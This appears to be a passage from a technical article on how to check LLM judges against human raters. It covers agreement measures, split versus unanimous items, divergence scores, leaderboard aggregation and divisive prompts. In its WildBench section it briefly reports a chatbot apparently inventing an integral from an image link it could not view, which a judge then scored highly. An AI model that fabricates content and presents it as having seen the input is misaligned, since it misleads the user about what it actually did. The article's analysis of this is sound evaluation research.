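A judge's lead on split items can also hide its mistakes on items where people agree. Suppose people split 75–25 on half the items in a test and all agree on the other half. Two people will agree on 81% of the items. A judge that follows the majority on every split item will also reach 81%, even if it gets one in eight of the unanimous items wrong. So a judge with "human-level" agreement may hide minority preferences and make errors that almost no person would make.

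### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a more careful procedure, which tests whether a judge represents a group of people as well as one of its members does. The evaluator needs at least three people to label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.

The evaluator leaves out one person at a time. For each item, the evaluator calculates the share of the remaining people whose label matches the judge's and the share whose label matches that of the person left out. If the judge's share is equal or higher, the judge counts as at least as good as that person on that item. The evaluator then calculates the percentage of items on which the judge was at least as good as the person, and the percentage on which the person was at least as good as the judge. Ties count towards both.

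A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's percentage is reliably higher than the person's percentage minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a judge. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained workers and 10 for crowd workers. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

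Whether a model passes depends largely on the allowance. Four models passed on nearly every dataset when the researchers raised it above 30 points, and failed on nearly every one when they lowered it below 5.

Suppose three people split on the necklace answers, voting A, A and B. The table compares each possible verdict with each person's vote.

| Judge's verdict | Against the first A voter | Against the second A voter | Against the B voter |
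|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal | Equal | Ahead |
| B | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Tie | Behind | Behind | Equal |

If two people prefer A and one prefers B, leaving out either A voter leaves one vote for each response. A judge that picks A or B matches one of those two votes, as the left-out voter does, but a judge that calls a tie matches neither. Leaving out the B voter leaves two A votes, and the B voter matches neither, so no judge can do worse. A judge that calls a tie because people are divided therefore falls behind two of the three people, while a judge that picks either response never falls behind.

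To rank judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average percentage of comparisons in which a judge is at least as good as the person left out. On this item, a judge averages 100% if it answers A or B, and 33% if it answers tie. They prove that when labels either match or don't, a judge that always gives the majority vote gets a perfect average. People who voted with the majority score the same as that judge, and anyone who voted differently scores lower, because leaving that person out removes a vote for their own label and none for the judge's.

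If people rate responses with numbers and the evaluator scores the judge by root-mean-square error, the judge does best by giving the average human rating. When five people rate a response 1 and another five rate it 5, that average is 3, which nobody chose. The judge can get the best possible score without giving any information about how much people disagree.

Calderon and colleagues don't present the test as a measure of disagreement. For subjective tasks, they call for methods that assess whether a judge can represent a range of opinions. They also discuss changing the test to give minority opinions more weight, for example when labelling hate speech, where the one person who recognises an offensive remark often comes from an underrepresented group.

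They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the items there, and pairs of experts agreed on 66%, so it would look as good as a person by the usual comparison. But with the basic prompt on the full dataset, it didn't win against any of the three experts.

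This failure is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. Each item had only about two expert labels, so leaving one expert out usually left a single vote as the reference. The researchers note that a judge is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot, because it becomes hard to tell whether the judge or the person left out better represents the rest. A judge may therefore fail because it is poor, because the raters were careless, or because the question divides people.

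A judge can also do well by repeating the most common answer. In SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, experts who scored factual consistency with the source gave the top score of 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and was at least as good as the person left out in 87% of comparisons, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet across all four qualities the experts rated, the correlation between Mistral's scores and theirs was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

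### Checking split and unanimous items separately

Scoring split items separately can show whether they are making a judge look good. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this with several datasets in *Beyond Correlation*. In one of them, MNLI, five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each item 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common label with the human majority label. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, except in the last column.

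| How the five people voted | Share of items | Between people | Claude with itself | Claude with the majority label | Claude matches the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over the whole dataset, Claude seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with each other (0.72 versus 0.70). This advantage comes entirely from the items on which people disagreed. On the unanimous items, Claude contradicted all five people 11% of the time. These are the errors an evaluator most needs to know about, but the overall figures don't show them.

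Part of the contrast between the groups comes from how the items were sorted. When five people split 3–2, only four of the ten pairs agree, so alpha must be near zero in a group chosen for such splits. When all five agree, alpha is exactly 1, although a sixth person might have chosen another label. The table therefore exaggerates how far Claude falls short of a new person on the unanimous items and how far it exceeds a new person on the disputed ones. Leaving one person out before sorting the items would make the comparison fairer.

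Elangovan and colleagues also show with simulated data that even a random labeller can look better than people. Two simulated people label each item 0 or 1, and a third labeller picks at random, so it agrees with either person about half the time, whatever they choose. If the two people agree on 90% of the items, the random labeller looks worse. If they agree on only 40%, it agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

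This is unlikely across a whole dataset, because two people who both guessed would still agree on half the items. It happens easily in a group of items the evaluator selected for disagreement. The simulation is therefore mainly a reason to read the last row of the MNLI table with caution. A judge that "beats" people on disputed items may have no skill on them, though Claude's 61% match is well above chance with three possible labels.

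Claude's agreement with itself barely fell on the disputed items, from 0.97 to 0.93, so an evaluator who ran the judge repeatedly to look for uncertainty would find very little on them. The sampling settings contributed to this by limiting the model at each step to its most likely options, up to a combined probability of 80%. If the model gave one label a probability of 80% or more, that label came up every time. The 0.93 shouldn't be taken as typical, because judges can be much less steady in other conditions. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how inconsistent judges are across text-generation tasks and benchmarks.

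MNLI concerns logic rather than preference, but Elangovan and colleagues also grouped MT-Bench comparisons with at least three human votes by how much people agreed. When their results for three pairs of systems are added together, GPT-4's original verdicts match the human label on 40 of 51 unanimous comparisons (78%), and on 39 of 59 where 60% to just under 80% of people gave the same answer (66%). In the second group, an average of about 68% of people gave the most common answer, so GPT-4 looked much like a typical rater. In the unanimous group, it disagreed with every rater 11 times. Because each comparison had so few votes, some of those 51 would probably have divided a larger group of people, but that is unlikely to explain all 11 disagreements.

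Sorting the items can also show what is wrong with a judge. When Mistral Large 2 scored summaries for coherence, its alpha with the median human score was higher on the most disputed items (0.55) than on unanimous ones (0.35). This is probably because of how it used the scale. People agreed most often on scores of 1 and 5, but Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, even though the median human score was 5 on over 24% of the items. An evaluator couldn't tell this from the overall alpha of 0.49 alone.

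### Comparing all the labels

Scoring the groups separately shows where a judge goes wrong, but it still counts only one label per item as correct, so a judge that always picks the majority's choice gets a perfect score in every group. Elangovan and colleagues therefore propose another measure, binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses all the human labels.

The evaluator first sorts the items into bins by their most common human label, or by the median score if people rated on a scale. Within each bin, the evaluator pools all the human labels and calculates the proportion of each one, then does the same for the judge's labels. The difference between the two sets of proportions is

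JS = ½ Σ h log₂(h / q) + ½ Σ m log₂(m / q)

Here h is the human proportion for a label, m is the judge's proportion, q is the average of the two, and the sums run over all labels. The result is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The final score is the average over the bins, weighted by the number of items in each.

Suppose a bin contains the items on which A was the most common choice, and people's votes in that bin were 60% for A and 40% for B.

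| Judge's verdicts in the bin | Divergence from the human votes |
|---|---|
| 100% A | 0.24 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.09 |
| 60% A, 40% B | 0 |

The judge that always names the majority's choice now scores worst of the three, though it scores best under majority-label accuracy.

However, pooling loses the connection between each label and its item. Suppose the bin holds ten items, and 60% of people prefer response A on each one. A judge could pick A with complete certainty on six items and B with complete certainty on the other four. Its pooled verdicts would match people's 60–40 split, so its divergence would be zero, even though it hid the split on every item and chose the less popular response on four.

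An example from Elangovan and colleagues has the same weakness. In it, three people score each of three items, and two judges each give one score per item.

| Scores from people | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 4 |

The first judge always gives a score that one of the people chose, while the second always gives a score that nobody chose. Krippendorff's alpha is −0.06 for both, because every score is one point away from the human median. Spearman's correlation, which compares how the items rank, is 0 for the first judge and 0.87 for the second, so it favours the worse one. The binned divergence correctly favours the first judge, at 0.46 against 0.64. (The researchers' code gives 0.56 and 0.65 because it uses natural logarithms and takes a square root, so values from the code and the formula aren't interchangeable.)

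But the whole difference comes from the third item. The first two items both have a median of 2 and fall into the same bin, where each judge gave one 1 and one 3. The measure can't detect that the second judge gave those scores to the wrong items.

Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can hide differences on individual items. They suggest pooling because evaluators often can't afford more than three ratings per item, which is too few to estimate a distribution. With enough ratings, they say, evaluators can calculate the divergence for each item separately. They also recommend reporting several measures together and plotting the human and judge labels for each bin.

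Some newer datasets keep more votes per item. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional script writers. At each turn, language models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, wrote an alternative to the writer's next line. Five people rated each alternative for how closely it matched the original in content and style, and for whether it was a reasonable reply. This produced 30,715 sets of five ratings. Evaluators can use them to check a judge separately on replies that all five people called reasonable, those that split them 4–1 and those that split them 3–2.

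UPHELD also contains replies chosen at random and paraphrases of the original line. As the researchers expected, people gave the random replies the lowest ratings and the paraphrases the highest. These items help check a judge because people's tastes can't explain a preference for a random reply.

Subasic and colleagues found that individual LLM judges and older automatic measures did not reliably predict the human ratings. Using a trained model to combine several of them improved the correlation with people by about 30%. As with panels of judges, a higher correlation doesn't show that the combined score identifies replies that raters disagreed on, so it can't replace checking each group separately.

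The researchers made reasonableness a yes-or-no question after raters in pilot studies struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. They concluded that forcing raters to choose would add noise and lower agreement.

### When a rater finds more than one answer reasonable

The usual check has this problem because it asks each rater for exactly one answer. The alternative, introduced in the section on ties, is to have each rater mark every answer that seems reasonable. The marked answers form a response set. Guerdan and colleagues examine what happens to the check when evaluators don't collect response sets.

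Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic. Of them, 30% consider only "yes" reasonable, 40% consider only "no" reasonable, and 30% could accept either. If those who could accept either choose "no" 80% of the time, the forced-choice result is 36% "yes" and 64% "no". Now suppose a judge accepts only "yes", only "no", or either answer in the same proportions, but chooses "yes" 80% of the time when it could accept either. Its result is 54% "yes". The majority label is "no" for people and "yes" for the judge, so the check records a disagreement even though the judge and the raters accept each answer equally often.

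A second judge might rate only "yes" as reasonable 36% of the time and only "no" as reasonable the other 64%. It would match the forced-choice votes exactly, even though it never rates both answers as reasonable. The usual check would rank this judge above the first one.

Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with a formula:

forced-choice votes = F × E × stable response sets

The stable response sets are the shares of people who would consistently accept each combination of answers if they rated carefully. The matrix E contains the probabilities that an error, such as a tired rater overlooking an answer, turns one response set into another. The matrix F contains the probabilities that a rater with a given response set picks each single answer. In the example, E changes nothing, and under F, 80% of the people who accept both answers pick "no". The model therefore separates real differences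 in interpretation from mistakes and from the way people choose between answers they find equally acceptable.

An evaluator who has only the forced-choice votes can't tell how many raters found both answers reasonable. A result of 36% "yes" could come from the population above, or from one in which 36% accept only "yes" and 64% accept only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that this problem remains even when raters make no errors, unless the task has a separate option for each set of answers a rater might find reasonable. Adding "maybe" to "yes" and "no" meets this requirement if raters know to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

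Guerdan and colleagues then simulated many judges and used different agreement measures to choose the best one. They had each chosen judge decide which outputs to filter, and counted how often its decisions matched those of the simulated population. When people and judges leaned in opposite directions on items where both answers were reasonable, agreement with the majority label became an unreliable way to choose a judge. Measures that compare the full proportions of answers did better. Evaluators can't detect these leanings from forced-choice votes, so Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing proportions whenever an evaluator has only such votes.

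Going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge even more than changing the agreement measure did. When the missing option was added to the task, one rating per item worked as well as three without it. Rater error had less effect than the researchers expected. It distorts the human labels but not the judges' verdicts, so it often leaves the order of the judges unchanged. All these results depend on how the researchers simulated people and judges.

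### How much a bad check can cost

Guerdan and colleagues also compared five real judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral Small, on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people rated for toxicity. The available data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, so the researchers didn't know what share of the people in it would also have accepted "toxic". They tried several values for this share, which they call β. The table shows how often the chosen judge would make the same filtering decision as people if a comment counted as toxic when at least half of the raters considered that label reasonable.

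| β | Judge chosen by agreement with the majority label | Judge chosen by squared error on response sets | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 96% | 100% |

The main result is in the row for β = 0.3. The usual check picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes the same decision as people 55% of the time, while Mistral Small would do so 84% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues report the gap as a 34% loss, relative to Mistral Small's 84%.

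In the rows with β up to 0.2, however, the usual check picked the best judge, while squared error on response sets picked a far worse one. At β = 0, squared error picked a judge that agreed with people's decisions only 6% of the time. The case study therefore shows that the right choice of measure depends on how many people would have accepted both answers, which nobody asked the raters.

A small change in β changes how many raters must choose a toxic label for a comment to reach the threshold. If everyone who chose a toxic label considers "toxic" reasonable, half of the raters must choose one when β is 0. When β is 0.3, only 29% must, because 30% of the remaining raters would also have accepted the label (0.29 + 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.50). A judge that calls many comments toxic therefore looks too strict when β is 0 and about right when β is 0.3.

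The later version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the comparison to nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks. Judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The wider comparison is stronger evidence than one dataset with an assumed β, but the 31% figure is a maximum, not an estimate of how much an evaluator would lose on a typical task.

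### What each measure rewards

Two measures can rank the same pair of judges in opposite orders. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this is always possible unless a better score on one measure guarantees a better score on the other. Suppose people split 60–40 in favour of A. One judge picks A in 100% of its runs, and another picks A in 45%. The first judge matches the majority label and the second doesn't, but the second is closer to the human vote, at 15 percentage points away instead of 40.

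This also happens with real judges. Elangovan and colleagues looked at 38 MT-Bench comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with at least three human votes. As a judge, GPT-4 matched the majority label more often than Claude 3 Sonnet did (61% against 50%), but Claude's verdicts diverged less from the human votes (a binned divergence of 0.13 against 0.18).

The table shows which judge would score best under each measure on items that split people 60–40, and what the evaluator needs from people.

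| Measure | Judge with the best score | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with individual people | Always names A | One rating per item, or two to compare people with each other |
| Agreement with the majority label | Always names A | Several ratings per item, even if only the majority label survives |
| Alternative Annotator Test | Always names A | At least three people who can be told apart, usually with 50 to 100 items |
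| Agreement with the majority label, by group | Always names A | Several separate ratings per item |
| Binned Jensen–Shannon divergence | Names A in 60% of its verdicts across the bin | About three separate ratings per item, and many items |
| Divergence on each item | Gives A 60% on that item | Enough ratings to estimate each item's vote share |
| Squared error on response sets | Gives the share of people who accept each answer | Response sets from several people per item |

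The first four measures suit an evaluator who wants the judge to pick the more popular response. Scoring the groups separately is the most informative of them because it shows whether the judge makes mistakes where people agree. The last three suit an evaluator who wants to know how people divide. Measuring each item separately can confirm that the judge has identified the right items, which the binned version can't, but even ten ratings give only a rough vote share (see the section on rater numbers).

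Measures of the difference between distributions also vary in how much they penalize a judge that names one winner. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the human votes from the judge's is infinite if the judge gives B no probability and even one person chose it. In the opposite direction, the divergence of a judge that always picks A from a 60–40 vote for A is only 0.74 with base-2 logarithms. On Civil Comments, Guerdan and colleagues selected different judges with the two directions for every β they tried. An evaluator who reports this divergence should therefore state which direction they used. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem because it is the same in both directions and can't exceed 1.

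An evaluator with just one rating per item can still reward a judge for reporting a split, as long as the judge gives a probability. The squared error used earlier to compare a winner, a tie and a vote share works here too. If q is the judge's probability for A and p is the true share of people who prefer A, the average squared error can be written as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the judge's error. The second comes from people's disagreement and is the same for every judge. On a 60–40 item, a judge that reports 60% for A averages 0.24, and one that is certain of A averages 0.40. Over enough items, scoring against single votes will therefore rank the judge that reports the true shares first.

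A judge's average squared error against one rating per item doesn't show how much of the error is its own. Part of it, p(1 − p), is unavoidable for any judge, where p is the share of people who prefer answer A, and the evaluator doesn't know p. A second person's rating of each item lets the evaluator estimate this part. Two people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half their disagreement rate estimates the unavoidable error. When people split 60–40 in favor of A, two people disagree 48% of the time, which puts the unavoidable error at 0.24. A judge that is certain of A has an average squared error of 0.40 on these items. Subtracting 0.24 leaves 0.16, the square of the 40-point gap between the judge's answer and the actual vote.

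## What happens when split items are added up into a leaderboard

A leaderboard combines verdicts on hundreds or thousands of prompts into one score per system. If the judge's errors on split items were random, they would largely cancel out. But a judge that always picks the majority's choice makes the same kind of error every time, because it gives one system full credit for the item and the other none, even though some people preferred it.

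### From verdicts to a win rate

Suppose people compare systems A and B on many prompts, and the judge always picks the majority's choice. The table shows A's win rate according to the judge and A's share of all the human votes.

| How people split | A's win rate from verdicts | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 for A on every prompt | 100% | 60% |
| 60–40 for A on half the prompts, 60–40 for B on the rest | 50% | 50% |
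| 60–40 for A on half the prompts, 90–10 for B on the rest | 50% | 35% |
| 55–45 for A on 60% of prompts, 90–10 for B on the rest | 60% | 37% |

In the first row, the judge puts the right system first but turns a moderate lead into a total one. On the Elo scale, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points, while a 100% win rate is an infinite lead. In the third row, the verdicts show a draw although B has 65% of the votes. In the last row, the less popular system wins. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't fix these errors, because they don't come from a small sample.

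The size of the error is

A's win rate − A's vote share = (votes for B on prompts A wins − votes for A on prompts B wins) / all votes

In the third row, 20% of all votes are for B on prompts that A wins, and 5% are for A on prompts that B wins, so A's win rate is 15 points too high. The errors cancel only when these two shares are equal, as in the second row. They don't cancel if one system wins narrowly and loses heavily. For example, a system whose long answers please a slight majority on most prompts and annoy nearly everyone on the others will do better with this judge than with voters.

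A leaderboard based on individual human votes avoids the problem, even with one voter per prompt. If people prefer A 60–40 on every prompt, A's win rate will be close to 60%. The error returns if the evaluator collects several votes per prompt and keeps only the majority label. A's expected win rate then rises to 65% with three votes per prompt and 68% with five.

Real judges and voters can differ by about as much as in the first row. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites an analysis by the team behind Chatbot Arena, in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons that visitors had voted on. When all twelve models chose the same response, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. A leaderboard built from those unanimous verdicts would give that response a win every time. Because each comparison had only one vote, the figure doesn't show whether people were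 split on each item, or mostly agreed with one another but disagreed with the judges on some items.

### Errors that favour the same systems

Many readers of a leaderboard care more about the order of the systems than the margins between them. The order can stay correct if the judge exaggerates every lead in the same way, but not if its errors repeatedly help the same systems.

Han and Kim had five judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely each judge's ranking matched the voters' ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each scored 0.89, reversing the voters' order for 2 of the 36 pairs of systems. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 0.67 (6 pairs reversed), and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.17 (15 pairs). Luna ran with its reasoning turned off,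 which may partly explain its low score.

Some of the differences between judges and voters correlated with which company made the system. Opus scored Anthropic's systems about 10 percentage points higher than voters did, and Alibaba's 19 points lower. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Collecting more verdicts from these judges wouldn't correct this. Among 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Opus failed to settle on the voters' choice in 8, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a post by the Collective Intelligence Project, also warns that Elo rankings can carry over judges' biases and hide them.

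With 25 verdicts, the best-matched judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, reliably identified the voters' choice in 22 of the 23 pairs, while 25 human votes were enough in only 15. Their verdicts varied less than individual votes, as expected of judges that usually side with the majority. This consistency means that a ranking needs fewer verdicts, but it also tends to widen the ranking's margins.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) assesses judges by the rankings they produce and also measures how decisive they are. The second measure is useful because a judge can rank models exactly as people do and still exaggerate every margin between them. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), a leaderboard on which 66 models judge one another, reports a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments. This correlation is good evidence that the models are in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show how many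 people would prefer the second-placed model to the first.

### Expert and crowd raters in "Whose Gold?"

Human labels can also change with the choice of raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, examines how much this affects a leaderboard. It uses 10,461 MultiPref comparisons between six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts rated each comparison.

With only two raters in each pool, an evaluator needs a rule for choosing the pool's label when they differ. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons, so the rule would decide about half of the expert pool's labels. Jha's main analysis avoids needing one by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which both pools were unanimous. The experts and the crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%, but both pools' labels ranked the six models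 in the same order. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, and their labels also ranked six models in the same order.

The next table shows the results of different rules on all MultiPref comparisons. "A, then B, then tie" means that when a pool's two raters differ, the label is A if either chose A, and B otherwise.

| Rule when a pool's raters differ | Pools name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
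|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Jha used the first rule for the leaderboard and regards the last result as an artefact, because raters chose B 1.78 times as often as A and the mirror-image rule moved no model. That seems right, but an evaluator who chose the last rule would still have published a leaderboard that depended on whose labels were used.

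The 9.2% could arise by chance, so it doesn't show how much experts and crowd workers differ. If everyone came from one population that split 82–18 on every item, two pairs of raters chosen at random would name opposite winners on about 9% of the items where both pairs were unanimous, leaving ties aside. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because the unanimous items are probably the easier ones, but it isn't a floor for the difference between the two kinds of rater. Shuffling each item's four raters between the pools would show how many reversals to expect by chance, but the paper doesn't report this test.

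The ranking stayed the same because most of the reversals cancelled out. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The change in the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The leaderboard's gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping, but did not.

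Jha then projected the result to larger leaderboards, assuming the models' win rates are evenly spaced over the same range. The probability that at least one model changes rank is 0.28 with six models, 0.86 with ten and 0.9997 with twenty. To support the projection, Jha notes that resampling the real items also changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time.

This match supports the projection less than it seems to, because the projection spaces six models 4.0 points apart, and four of the five real gaps are under 3 points. With the real gaps, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.6, twice the resampled figure, so it may overstate the risk. A change in the ranking can also be as small as two neighbours trading places. The 0.86 is therefore a rough estimate, but a change is more likely with ten models than with six, because ten models in the same range have to sit closer together.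 An unchanged ranking of six models is therefore little evidence that a leaderboard with dozens of entries would stay the same.

Jha also tested whether LLM judges agree more with crowd labels or expert labels. Three small open-weight models (two Qwen3.6 models and one Gemma 4) each judged 2,500 comparisons in both orders. When a judge's verdict stayed the same in both orders, it matched the crowd label more often than the expert label, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points for the three judges. In Jha's planned main analysis, which included all items, the lean toward the crowd was only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges a difference of zero was within the margin of error.

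The cause of the lean is unclear. Jha suggests that these models may have learned from crowd workers' preferences, but doesn't test this. The experts may also have agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did, which would make their combined label harder for any judge to match. Other choices had larger effects. Swapping the order reversed 24% to 45% of verdicts, and when Jha changed only the output format, one judge gave the same answer on 47.2% of items. Results from three small models may not apply to the larger judges that many leaderboards use.

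### Divisive prompts in WildBench

WildBench is a benchmark of roughly 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Zhang and colleagues used their five-class reward model to predict how divisive five leading systems' responses to each prompt would be on average, then ranked the prompts by that prediction. Among the top 50 prompts, WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21 cases where some systems complied and others refused, and responses that asked clarifying questions usually lost. The preference for compliance was less one-sided on MultiPref, where complying responses lost some comparisons. At least 21 of the other prompts in the top 50 involved neither a refusal dispute nor ambiguity.

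The published examples show that a high divisiveness score can have different causes. One user asked for a violent, suggestive story set in the *Resident Evil* games. GPT-4 Turbo wrote it and received 8 out of 10, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and received 4. People could reasonably disagree about which response is better. Another user posted a link to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. GPT-4 Turbo said that it couldn't view images, asked for the formula and received a 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image, worked through an integral and received an 8. The systems probably saw only the text of the link. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up the integral, and the judge was wrong to score its response higher.

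A system that refused on all 21 prompts would lose about two points from its overall win rate on a benchmark of this size. That loss is small, but larger than the 0.8 points separating two of the models in Jha's ranking. The effect could be larger, because the researchers read only the top 50 prompts and there may be similar cases further down.

### Should evaluators remove divisive prompts?

Zhang and colleagues propose that benchmarks of general ability use only items on which people mostly agree. Systems would then no longer get lower ability scores because of their policies on refusals or clarifying questions, and nobody would have to decide which policy is right.

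The objection to removing divisive prompts is that it also removes those on which systems' policies differ. Two systems could then get the same score even though one writes a violent story and the other declines, and a buyer may care more about that than about a small difference in general ability. WildBench examples from Zhang and colleagues support this concern. The largest gaps between two responses' scores are 4, 4 and 5 points for the three most divisive prompts, and 0, 1 and 0 for the three least divisive, which include a question about walkable cities. Six prompts can't establish a general pattern, but a benchmark made only of prompts like the last three would barely distinguish the systems.

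Removing split prompts can also hide the judge's errors. The invented integral should stay in a test of ability, with a judge that can recognise the problem. Removal also doesn't guarantee an accurate win rate. In the earlier example of a false draw, dropping every prompt with a majority below 75% leaves only the 90–10 prompts, and B's win rate becomes 100% although it has 65% of the original votes.

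The reward model is also too weak to remove most divisive items. Its AUROC is 0.65. If 15% of items are strongly divisive, as in HelpSteer2, the bell-curve estimate used earlier implies that removing the 5% of items it ranks as most divisive would eliminate only about 11% of the divisive items, and two thirds of the removed items would not be divisive. Averaging over five responses may work better, but nobody has measured it on WildBench. Zhang and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors examine the flagged prompts before removing them, which is a sensible way to use a detector this weak.

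On balance, it is reasonable to leave policy disputes out of a score meant to measure general ability, but there is little reason to delete the prompts. An evaluator can move them to a separate list and report how often each system complied, refused or asked a question. Nobody then has to judge which response is better, and readers can apply their own policy.

### Leaderboards that use vote shares

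To show more of how people split than a single win rate does, an evaluator can calculate win rates from vote shares, publish separate scores for agreed and split items, or report results by rater group. In the false draw example, B's win rate calculated from vote shares is 65%. Separate scores show that A gets 60% of the votes on the split prompts and B gets 90% on the agreed ones.

Vote shares are the easiest to adopt, because averaging individual votes already gives the right share. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reported more than 82 million votes by June 2026. Its visitors vote for free, but they are self-selected, so the shares describe Arena's users and not the general public.

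Recruiting a more representative group costs money. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. It ranks 28 models using the votes of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chats with two models at once for at least three turns, then picks an overall winner or a tie. A model's score is its expected total from one comparison with each of the other models, counting a win as one point and a tie as half a point. HUMAINE weights the results to match census data.

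HUMAINE paid participants £9 an hour, or £2.25 for a comparison of about 15 minutes, so its roughly 24,000 comparisons came to about £54,000 in participant payments. Han and Kim paid about $157 for all five of their judges. A judge that predicts vote shares could replace people at a similarly low price, but the evidence so far suggests that such judges are poor at identifying which items are split.

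An overall vote share of 60% also can't show whether people split 60–40 on every prompt or agreed with one another on each.

### Separate scores for agreed and split items

Separate scores address that problem, but they require several votes on the same pair of responses. Comparing two systems with ten raters on each of 500 prompts takes 5,000 ratings. That would cost £11,250 at HUMAINE's rate, although rating a single pair of responses should take less time than a conversation. The evaluator also has to collect new votes whenever a system joins, because the existing votes cover only the earlier systems' responses.

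Researchers already test judges this way, as Jiang and colleagues did with the items raters disagreed on most. None of the chatbot leaderboards discussed here publishes such scores for the systems it ranks.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition of the closest active benchmark, a competition on learning from disagreement between raters. Teams try to predict the proportions of human answers or the answers of individual raters, so a system that predicts only the majority leaves out part of the task. The organisers are keeping the competition page open for new entries, and they say the best way to score predictions of ratings on an ordered scale still needs more thought. The competition measures how well models predict disagreement, but it doesn't compare the quality of chatbots' responses.

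### Results by rater group

HUMAINE also publishes rankings by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Its statistical model gives each system an overall strength, then adds an adjustment for each group a rater belongs to. This lets the researchers estimate the effect of age separately from the effect of political affiliation.

Age changed the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did best with older users. Some of the movement is probably due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But the groups were of similar size, so chance doesn't easily explain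 why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity.

Each group needs enough votes for its own ranking. HUMAINE collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of 22 groups, and many people counted towards more than one. The groups may also fail to capture the differences that matter. People who like brief answers and people who like detailed ones probably exist in every age group, and a group's average hides their disagreement just as an overall average does.

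Arena votes also differ between groups. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided the votes by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. For example, voters who wrote prompts in languages other than English clearly favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash over Claude Opus 4 Thinking, although Claude was the stronger model overall.

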